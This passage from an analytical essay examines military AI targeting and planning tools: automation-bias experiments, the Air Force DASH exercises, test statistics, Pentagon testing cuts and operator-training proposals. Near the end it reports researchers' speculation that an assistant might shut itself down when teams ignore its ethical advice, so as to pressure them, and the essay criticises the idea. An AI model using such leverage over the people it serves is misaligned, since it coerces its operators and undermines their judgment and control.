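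The students had little chance of noticing that the robot was faulty, because nobody told them which answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have worked it out, since the robot had admitted it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. But a student who was right 72 per cent of the time would have disagreed with an independent adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time in about four of the 12 rounds, compared with six for the random robot.

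The students also deferred mainly when they were unsure. Those who reversed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. The experiment is good evidence that unsure people readily defer to a machine of unknown accuracy, but it doesn't show that they would keep deferring after seeing it fail.

### When an operator makes a good tool worse

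An operator who is less trusting can also make the results worse. For example, suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 cases. If its operator corrects 6 of the 15 errors but overrides 10 of the right answers, together they get 85 + 6 − 10 = 81 cases right, which is 4 fewer than the tool alone.

The operator overrode the tool 16 times and was right 6 times, or 37.5 per cent. If each case has only two possible answers, an override improves the score only when the tool is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. This tool is wrong 15 per cent of the time on average, so the operator needs a warning sign that raises the chance of an error above 50 per cent. Such a sign would have to be more than 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7, times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. The operator overrode 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 12 per cent of the right ones, so whatever sign the operator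 relied on was only 3.4 times as common among the wrong ones.

The weather might be a better sign. Suppose the tool makes most of its errors in haze, and the operator judges hazy pictures better than the tool does:

| | Clear | Haze | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Tool alone is right | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Operator alone is right | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Tool in clear weather, operator in haze | 76 | 14 | 90 |

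To reach 90, the operator has to know the tool's record in each kind of weather, their own record on the same kinds of picture, and whether there is haze now. The operator's own record is easy to forget. If they were right in only 7 of the 20 hazy cases, they would do better to accept the tool's answer even in haze, or to look for another source.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), discussing how to buy tools in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, argue that a tool that is 95 per cent reliable may do worse in use than one that is 90 per cent reliable if its users struggle to make up for its failures. For example, if users correct none of the first tool's 5 errors out of 100 cases and override 4 right answers, they end up with 91 right answers. If users of the second tool correct 5 of its 10 errors and override only 1 right answer, they reach 94. Helmer and colleagues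 add that many military systems rely on a person to catch the machine's errors, but testers seldom check whether people do, and often fail to count the right answers that people override.

A count of right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the tool recommends strikes, the operator who scored 81 might have stopped six strikes on homes but missed ten launchers. A commander could reasonably prefer that operator to the tool alone.

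### The Air Force's DASH exercises

The US Air Force has compared people and software on planning problems. In its DASH exercises in Las Vegas (the name stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies and Air Force programmers build tools over about two weeks and try them out with military staff. The Air Force held three rounds in 2025:

| Round | Task | Speed | Quality |
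|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Responding to events, from enemy targets to aircraft that needed fuel | Seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Errors on a par with people's; about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid |
| DASH 3 | Producing whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, against 48% of people's |

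The rounds differed too much for the table to show that software overtook people within a year.

In DASH 1, the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. Having half the staff use AI first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of AI.

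Published speed figures for DASH 2 differ. The 8 seconds and 16 minutes come from Major General Robert Claude, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from them that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the exercise, said that recommendations came 16 times faster. The smaller figure may include more of the human work, but neither officer explained the difference.

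The officers also described quality differently. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* described the software as about as accurate as people, while Claude stressed that some of the plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Both descriptions can be true, since people also produce plans that fail. But an officer needs to know about infrared sensors to catch such an error, and the software produces far more plans to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of every 300 were not. The software ranked its suggestions, so an officer could look only at the top few, but a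 program that fails to account for cloud when it writes a plan will probably make the same mistake when it ranks the plan.

DASH 3 produced the widest gap in quality, partly because the people did badly. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic signals. The staff had about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material and forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the same material beforehand so that its software could read all of it. The comparison also set the best of several tools against the staff's overall result, and the best member of the staff would presumably have beaten 48 per cent.

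Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced events such as airfield closures by hand. This may have made DASH 3 easier for the software, because the kind of error that Claude had described in DASH 2 had less chance to appear.

The result still matters because software that retains every briefing helps staff facing an unfamiliar problem under pressure, which is common in war. However, the 97 per cent figure describes the tool's plans before anyone approved or changed them. Staff might have raised it by catching the remaining errors or lowered it by rejecting good plans.

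Later rounds have combined several tools. In May 2026, the Air Force linked three, so that the first identified objects, the second matched them with weapons or other means, and the third produced courses of action. A captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The early results covered speed and the number of options, but not the share of plans that were workable. That share matters more when tools are linked, because errors compound from one step to the next, as they could in the Gaza strikes. Henley (2026) again emphasised speed in announcing the latest DASH round.

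### Learning whether the tool was right

The operator who scored 81 could do better with separate records for clear weather and haze, but someone has to find out what was really in the pictures. Without that information, operators cannot calibrate their trust, because they cannot tell when the tool has done well or badly.

Feedback in military work is often scarce. An operator who learns the truth about one output in ten would know only 20 results after 200 outputs. A tool that is right 85 per cent of the time would typically have made three errors among those 20. A tool that is right only 70 per cent of the time would have made three or fewer about one time in nine, so the operator could mistake it for the better tool. Only about four of the 20 results would come from hazy pictures, too few to show that haze caused the errors.

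Feedback also depends on the decision. If an analyst approves a strike, a drone may film what happens. If the analyst rejects the target, the truck drives away and usually nobody finds out what it was carrying. The operator would therefore learn nothing from the ten wrong overrides in the example, and might keep making the same mistake for years. Holbrook and colleagues mention an opposite danger. If a force presumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise, its records will make the tool look more accurate than it is.

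When people don't find out whether a tool's advice was right, they may treat its agreement with them as evidence that it was. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants who heard the robot agree and kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random. An operator who has agreed with a tool all week may feel that it is reliable, even if nobody has checked any of its outputs.

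Operators can also become less careful about checking a tool that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice also applies, because operators of a very good tool see few errors to learn from.

### Confidence scores, explanations and practice

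Designers often try to make up for missing feedback by showing how confident the tool is. People respond to such information, but they may do so even when it is wrong. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. A confidence score beside a picture may influence people more. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test where people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, each with a high, medium or low confidence score assigned at random. The researchers expected people to see the face with the high score as the closest match. If people do that, showing a wrong score is worse than showing none, because it changes how they see the evidence they would use to check it.

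The evidence that explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI is weak. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser. Written explanations slightly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and visual explanations also helped only slightly. Having the AI ask the user questions worked significantly better, with people following more of its correct suggestions and fewer of its wrong ones. A question probably helps because the user has to look at the evidence again, while an explanation can just make the answer sound convincing. In DASH 2, tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made staff more confident, but nobody reported whether it made them more accurate.

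Asking people to judge before they see a machine's advice does not by itself stop them from deferring to it. Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments judged first and still often changed their judgments to match the advice.

Practice seems more promising, provided that it includes the tool's mistakes. The best warning comes from a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

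Years of practice at reading mammograms therefore reduced the loss only from about 60 points to 37. The ten good suggestions were also a kind of practice, but readers learned from them to trust the machine too much. In the aircraft experiment, people learned from the five practice rounds how good they were at the task, but nothing about how good the adviser was. Operators need to learn both their own accuracy and the adviser's, from cases that resemble the ones they will face.

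### What volunteers can tell us about trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from civilians at this task. Their later study with Samotin weakens that defence, because cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The cadets had more training than the civilians, but they were not serving officers, and most had probably never used a targeting tool in an operation.

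Experiments on students and volunteers can reveal general tendencies, such as deferring more when unsure. The results from radiologists give some reason to think that such tendencies survive professional training. But the rates do not transfer, so the 67 per cent of judgements that online volunteers reversed after a memory test does not predict how many a trained crew would reverse. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedure. A real analyst can look at a picture again, compare it with other sources and ask a colleague, which should reduce errors.

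Real work also brings pressures, such as fatigue, that a volunteer does not face in a 12-minute survey. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested software that points out possible undersea threats. The software did not improve detection when people were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, although their detection with the software did not get worse.

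Volunteers also decide alone and can reject the advice without consequences. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures instruct staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not an individual's bias. They propose studying this through experiments with teams. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name had superiors who wanted more targets. An experiment would have to include such superiors to predict what officers in that position would do.

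## Testing tools with their users and training operators

An armed force about to adopt a tool can run more realistic experiments than those done with volunteers, because it has trained crews, working procedures and superiors who want results. But Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how well it fits its operators.

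In 2024, the US Defense Department issued guidance on including human systems integration in tests of AI. The term means fitting equipment, its users, their training and their procedures to one another. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test, because neglecting them leads to costly rework. Testers are also meant to pass their results to the people who plan how the military will use the tool.

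### From a model's score to a crew's decisions

Developers score the courtyard model on stored data by running it on, say, 10,000 labelled pictures not used in its training and counting the correct labels. A computer can do this in an afternoon. The result shows how often the model labels similar pictures correctly, but the test does not include any analyst, radio link or database.

Testing the same tool with its users takes more steps:

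1. Testers write down the job: who looks at the screen, what else they can see, how long they have and how serious each kind of mistake is.
2. They connect the tool to the actual camera, link and database, and check whether anything reaches the screen late or out of date.
3. They give trained analysts cases whose true answers the testers know. The analysts do some with the tool and some without, in random order, so that practice does not look like a benefit of the tool.
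4. They count how many wrong outputs the analysts catch and how many right ones they override, and they time the decisions.
5. They stop some runs, blank the screen and ask the analysts how old the picture was or whether the link was working.
6. They repeat the test with a failing link, a tired crew or a commander who keeps asking for more targets.

| | Model scored on stored data | Tool tested with its users |
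|---|---|---|
| What takes part | The model | The model, its data links, the display, the analysts and the procedure |
| Number of cases | Thousands | Usually hundreds |
| Main result | Share of labels that are right | Share of decisions that are right, with errors caught and right answers overridden |
| A problem it can find | Poor performance in haze | A ninety-second limit that leaves no time to check |
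| A problem it can miss | An old database entry that the display hides | A failure that happens once in 1,000 cases |

Testers also use eye tracking and ask operators to report their own fatigue and workload. A questionnaire about trust is less useful because it only records how operators feel. Their decisions to accept or reject a tool's outputs show whether their trust is calibrated. If analysts accept nearly all of a tool's outputs in haze, where it does much worse than in clear weather, their trust is badly calibrated regardless of their questionnaire answers.

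Testers can easily leave out measuring human performance, even when everyone favours "human-centred" testing. At Helmer and colleagues' 2024 conference session, most of the audience agreed that such testing means trying a system with operators in its intended setting, but more disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance. Only a fifth of the audience worked in testing, so the vote is weak evidence of what professional testers think.

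Browne and Bailey propose five criteria for judging whether a military AI system is ready for use. One is human readiness, which means that users know the tool's limits and have procedures for using it. A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each criterion, so high accuracy could not make up for an untrained crew. The hard part is deciding where to set the minimums, which they mostly leave open.

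### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose analysts using the tool complete 300 trials without approving a strike on a harmless truck. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 independent successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and it would be smaller still if the failure rate were higher. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

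If a tool completes n trials without a failure, testers can find the upper limit on its failure rate p, at 95 per cent confidence, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p of roughly 3 ÷ n. They need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. A force that struck 1,000 targets a day with a failure rate just under 1 per cent would hit nearly ten wrong targets daily.

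The trials must also be independent. Ten trials by each of 30 analysts are not 300 independent trials, because an analyst who never checks the age of a picture will probably make the same mistake again. In the extreme case, each analyst either always fails on such pictures or never does. The test then has an effective sample of only 30, and if none of them fail, it shows only that fewer than about 9.5 per cent of all analysts would fail.

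The number of trials needed grows quickly as testers add conditions. Six conditions (weather, time of day, terrain, link quality, crew tiredness and time allowed) with three levels each form 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and 300 trials of each would make 218,700 trials. Helmer and colleagues note that testers can get tens of participants at best for most systems. Thirty analysts who each did 20 trials a day would need 364.5 days with no days off. Testers would like to replace some of the people with simulated ones, but nobody has yet shown that such simulations predict what real operators do.

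### How testers choose fewer combinations

Testers can start by excluding combinations that will not occur, such as deep snow in a desert summer. They can also test the model alone on thousands of stored pictures, which takes less effort than trials with people. If the model performs equally well in all three kinds of terrain, testers can probably devote fewer of the trials with people to terrain.

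For the rest, statisticians have worked out tables that pick a small, balanced set of combinations. One table uses only 18 of the 729 but includes every pair of levels, such as haze with a tired crew, exactly twice. At 300 trials per combination, the 30 analysts would complete all 5,400 trials in nine days.

The saving depends on failures rarely requiring three or more conditions at once. Six conditions with three levels each contain 540 three-way combinations, and 18 rows can cover at most 360 of them. If the crew fails only when haze, tiredness and a slow link coincide, the test may miss the failure. Perrow's theory of accidents is about such unexpected combinations, so testers should add the three-way combinations that experienced operators fear most.

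Testers could cut the number of trials further, to 17 in each of the 18 rows, or 306 in all. If none failed, the average failure rate across the rows would probably be below 1 per cent. But in any single row, 17 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16 per cent, so the average is of little use to a commander who expects to work mostly in that row's conditions.

Errors are scarce too. A tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time produces about 15 errors in 300 trials. If analysts catch nine of the 15, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 84 per cent. If testers instead plant 120 wrong outputs in 300 trials and analysts catch 72, the range narrows to between 51 and 69 per cent. But analysts who see the tool fail in 40 per cent of cases will become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in normal use. Planting fewer errors among many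 correct outputs is more realistic but takes more trials.

These tests require testers to know the right answer. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report on decision-support tools from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Testers can find out what was on a truck, but they cannot run the same war 300 times to see how often a tool correctly predicts the enemy's next move. A buyer should therefore be suspicious of a precise failure rate for such a tool.

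### When a change makes old results inapplicable

A test result applies to the combination of model, camera, time limit and analysts that was tested. A new model may fail on different pictures from the old one. A new camera may show a tank with a fifth as many pixels along its length. Cutting the ninety-second limit to 45 seconds leaves the code unchanged, but analysts who used the second half of that time to phone a colleague will no longer do so. Browne and Bailey point out that a system that was ready when deployed can later become "un-ready" because someone retrains the model or its performance drifts. Michael Boardman, one of Helmer's co-authors, argues that testing must be repeated whenever the setting changes, if necessary quickly and close to the fighting.

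Changing one part of a system invalidates only the test results that depend on that part. A new radio, for example, doesn't affect the model's score on stored pictures. Testers who record which parts each result depends on can repeat only the affected tests. Results for the whole crew depend on nearly every part, so they are usually the first to become outdated, and they are also the most expensive to replace.

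When a model is updated, testers can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored pictures. Suppose the two disagree on 400 of 10,000 pictures, and the new version is right on 300 of those and the old version on the other 100. Accuracy has gone up by two percentage points, which is all the supplier is likely to advertise. Analysts have never had a chance to learn the 100 new errors, so it makes sense to begin trials with analysts on those pictures. This comparison can't find new errors in conditions that the stored pictures leave out.

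### The Pentagon's testers since 2025

American policy has moved towards faster updates. In January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release will be a primary criterion for future purchases. Running the 18-row test would take nine of those 30 days, not counting the time needed to plan it, analyse the results and fix any problems found.

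The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said barriers in testing and other areas now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports. Guidance on testing with users is not statutory, so a programme under time pressure can easily skip it.

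There is a serious case for speed. An army that waits a year for a perfect test keeps using an older tool that may be worse, and in Ukraine the enemy changes its jamming and camouflage far more than once a year. The strategy also still includes testing. AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "continuous test and evaluation" beside rapid model updates. Continuous testing could suit frequently updated software better than a single big test before delivery, but it needs people to do it.

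The Pentagon has shrunk the office that oversees such work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks how the armed services test weapons under realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals such as rifles jamming in Vietnam. In slides from 2023, Alexander warned that the services might field AI before testers could define an adequate test for it, and listed defining such a test among the office's research priorities. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

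The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. By GAO's count, authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The list of programmes under oversight also shrank, from 265 to 173, but the load still rose from about three programmes per post to almost six. If the list stayed at 173, the load had fallen to just under four by January.

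In a letter of 12 August 2026, members of the Senate and House armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). (It is unclear why the letter gives the starting number of civilian posts as 126.) The members argue that the Pentagon is not meeting the 2026 defence act's requirement to request enough money for the office to do its job. Earlier committee versions of the act also called for teams to manage and assess AI models, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

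The campaign against Iran showed that AI software can handle thousands of targets, and some officials think the war has also settled whether the software works. In Pentagon testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) said of AI in the campaign, "The question now is not whether it works". Whether it works in the testers' sense depends on how many of those targets were correctly identified in the records, which were wrong about at least one, the school in Minab.

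Legal review does not reliably cover software that recommends targets. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to determine whether the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. A drone that steers itself into a target clearly needs a review, but software that recommends targets is harder to classify because it destroys nothing itself and a person makes the decision. One state may review it as part of a method of warfare, while another may treat it as an ordinary intelligence tool and skip the review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover decision-support tools. They think these tools have escaped scrutiny because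 people wrongly presume that a human choice at the end is enough. A lawyer who did review such a tool would need the results of tests with users, since the model's score alone doesn't show what a crew will strike.

### Should everyone learn how the technology works?

Testing finds a tool's weak points, but operators still have to recognise them in use. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that everyone involved needs a basic understanding of how machine learning works. They compare training a model to drawing a curve through scattered points. The curve is usually close to the truth where the points are dense, but it also continues where there are none, so the model gives answers there too, with no sign that they are guesses.

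The best argument for this is that such knowledge is useful before an operator has any experience with the tool, and remains useful after an update. An analyst on the first day of a job knows nothing about the tool's record, but one who understands the curve will expect poor answers about anything unlike the training data, and won't be reassured by a high score. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of software that flags unusual movements but may miss a slow change, because each small step looks normal. An analyst who understands this can watch for slow changes, and will probably need to keep doing so with next year's version.

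They also show how a good score can mislead. A model that is right about 95 per cent of single images may have to inspect a large object in 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. They conclude that one should expect a wrong result every time, which overstates even their own figure. Errors on images of the same object also tend to occur together, because the same glare or dirt affects many of the images. If all the errors fell on the same few objects, only 5 per cent of objects would have any. The true figure lies between these two and has to be measured.

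The proposal's main weakness is that operators with general knowledge can identify kinds of failure but not how often they happen. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father but still answered that the surgeon was his mother, because the question resembled a famous riddle. An operator who knows why this happened will be wary of questions that look familiar. But if the model gets 98 per cent of such questions right, a wary operator may override more good answers than bad ones. A course on machine learning would also have done little to help the target developers at Minab, whose error came from a record that a person had typed. They needed to know how entries got into the database and who checked them.

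### Learning to handle a tool like a dog

Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, doubts that understanding the mechanism matters most. Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems roughly as a handler treats a military dog. Handlers cannot see into the dog's mind, but they work with it throughout its training, learn what upsets it and develop a feel for when it is about to misbehave. Wood wants future operators of an AI system to be present while developers train it, see the training data and the system's mistakes, and deliberately try to break it. Operators would also help with repairs and have a say in any retraining.

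The strongest argument for training analysts with the tool is that they get feedback. The experiments on reliance suggested that analysts seldom find out during an operation what a truck was carrying. In training, every picture has already been labelled, so in two weeks an analyst might compare 1,000 of the model's answers with the correct ones, perhaps more than in years of operations. Trying to break the tool also shows them failures that are rare in ordinary use. The intuition they gain from this practice is fast, which matters when they have only ninety seconds to decide.

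Wood recognises several limits of the comparison. A dog's mistake affects one place, while a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Many of a dog's errors come from fear and frenzy, but a machine's may come from bad data or electronic interference, so handlers need to look for different signs. Soldiers may also grow too fond of a machine they should be ready to lose, as when one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

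Wood concedes in a footnote that owners who trust their pets are not always better at predicting what the pets will do, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. If familiarity raises trust faster than it improves prediction, it makes trust less well calibrated. The inexperienced radiologists who saw ten good suggestions in a row became familiar with their tool in this way.

### What happens after an update

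Wood suggests pairing a handler with a program that can move from one drone to another, so that soldiers don't risk their lives for a machine. If the drone were lost, the handler would still have the same partner. A software update, by contrast, may change a drone's behaviour overnight, even though the drone itself stays the same.

Suppose a model makes ten errors in 100 cases, all in haze, and its operator has learned to catch eight of them. A new version makes only five errors, but they happen at dusk, and the operator catches just one. Four errors now get through instead of two, even though the model has improved. Dog handlers have less of this problem because a dog changes more slowly and its handler sees the change happen.

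Wood argues that handlers should take part in the retraining. This is practical for a small unit that works closely with a supplier, as some Ukrainian drone crews do, but much less so for a platform with thousands of users. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon wanted to extend its AI to more than three million people. Hardly any of them could attend the training of a commercial language model, let alone every month. The rest would have to rely on the few people who had attended and on a written list of what had changed.

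Wood argues that handlers will learn that any new environment is a challenge, and should be cautious there. That is sound advice if they notice that the environment is new. They can easily notice snow, but an officer listening to a man's voice could not tell from it that Gaza's residents had changed how they shared their phones.

A dog in a strange place may hesitate or look back at its handler. The pilots and tank commanders in Wood's other examples, who sense when something is wrong, work with machines that shake, smell and make noise. An image-recognition model gives no such sign, and may score the snow-covered haystack as highly as it would a real tank. Designers would have to add a signal, such as a warning that a picture is unlike the training data. Even that warning would fail when a picture looks familiar but the significance of what it shows has changed, as when a military building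 now houses a school.

Wood also wants handlers to bear responsibility for what the system does and to halt a strike that looks too dangerous. This is reasonable if they have enough time and information. A handler who sees only a coloured box and an undated database entry would take the blame despite having had little control.

### Practising together, and how to compare the proposals

The two proposals overlap, since both would teach operators about the limits of their tools. Wood wants handlers to know about the training data and its gaps as part of basic literacy. Stadelmann and colleagues want "co-learning labs", in which a team practises realistic missions with its AI while cameras and other sensors record everything. The team learns when the system is reliable, and developers use the recordings to adapt the system to the team. In one of their examples, a rescue team has to decide within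 seconds whether an injured person is the missing soldier or the bait in an ambush. The team's sergeant would have learned in the lab which signs suggest that the system is missing something.

Adapting the system to each team would make testing harder. If 50 teams had 50 different versions, 300 clean trials of one version would show little about the other 49, and testing every version 300 times would take 15,000 trials. Stadelmann and colleagues also speculate that teams would be more likely to follow an assistant's ethical advice if it might shut itself down after they ignored it too often. That would give soldiers a reason to accept advice they thought was wrong, when the labs are meant to do the opposite.

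Neither article reports a trial of its proposal. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that training could make operators overconfident. A direct comparison would not be difficult. Researchers could give one group of analysts a day of lessons on how models learn, a second group a day of practice with one tool and its known errors, and a third group half a day of each. All three groups would judge the same cases with that tool, and later with an updated version in unfamiliar terrain. The practice group would probably do best at first. If performance fell less after the update in the group taught how models learn, as supporters of that training should expect, an army could divide training time according to how often its software changes.

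Until someone runs such a trial, it seems sensible to start with a short general course to teach operators that their experience can go out of date, and to spend most of the remaining time practising on cases with known answers. For a drone module that changes twice a year, this practice could take up nearly all of the training. Users of a platform whose models change every month need to be less attached to any one version and to be reliably told what the latest tests found.

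### Qualifying operators and recording mistakes

CSET's report proposes that commanders decide when and where their forces may use a decision-support tool. Operators would train on the tool's limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination suited to their role. Units would need regular certification and would share performance data with analysts and testers. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, who would share new information and record faults and user mistakes, much as safety officers do for accidents.

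An exam that asks operators to recite the tool's limits would have pushed the Patriot crews back into rote learning. A better one would show operators a mix of right and wrong outputs, and penalise them for rejecting right ones as well as for accepting wrong ones. It also has to be long enough that weak operators are unlikely to pass by luck. If an exam contains 20 wrong outputs and operators must catch 16 to pass, one who catches 70 per cent of errors in the long run still has about a 24 per cent chance of passing.

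Regular certification deals with fading skills and crew changes, but a fixed schedule doesn't suit software well. If a unit certifies every January and its model changes every month, by December it is using a model eleven versions newer than the one it certified with. It would be better for certain changes to trigger a new check: a new model, a new sensor, a move to different terrain or a shorter time limit. A small update might need only an hour with the cases on which the old and new versions disagree, while a new region might need a full exercise. If checks weren't scaled to the change, commanders would either recertify constantly or ignore the rule.

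The responsible AI officer could do some of an integrator's work, but more powerful people could likewise overrule an officer who reported a problem. CSET proposes that these officers report incidents to a higher authority, which would help. They would be more effective if they could also suspend a tool until someone had dealt with a serious fault, because people can ignore a report. On the *Gettysburg*, the next watch did not know about the IFF failures, though many of the crew had seen them.

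Incident records are probably the cheapest of CSET's proposals and could be the most useful, if units also record how often they use the tool. Twelve errors are a rate of 1.2 per cent in 1,000 uses but 0.012 per cent in 100,000, and a list of incidents alone doesn't show the difference. Each entry needs the software version and the conditions, or nobody can tell whether an update solved the problem. As with unflagged targets, units should also check a random sample of cases in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

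CSET expects openness about such records to build trust, but the Pentagon has recently become less open about its test results. By 31 July 2026, it had removed all of its operational testing office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter.
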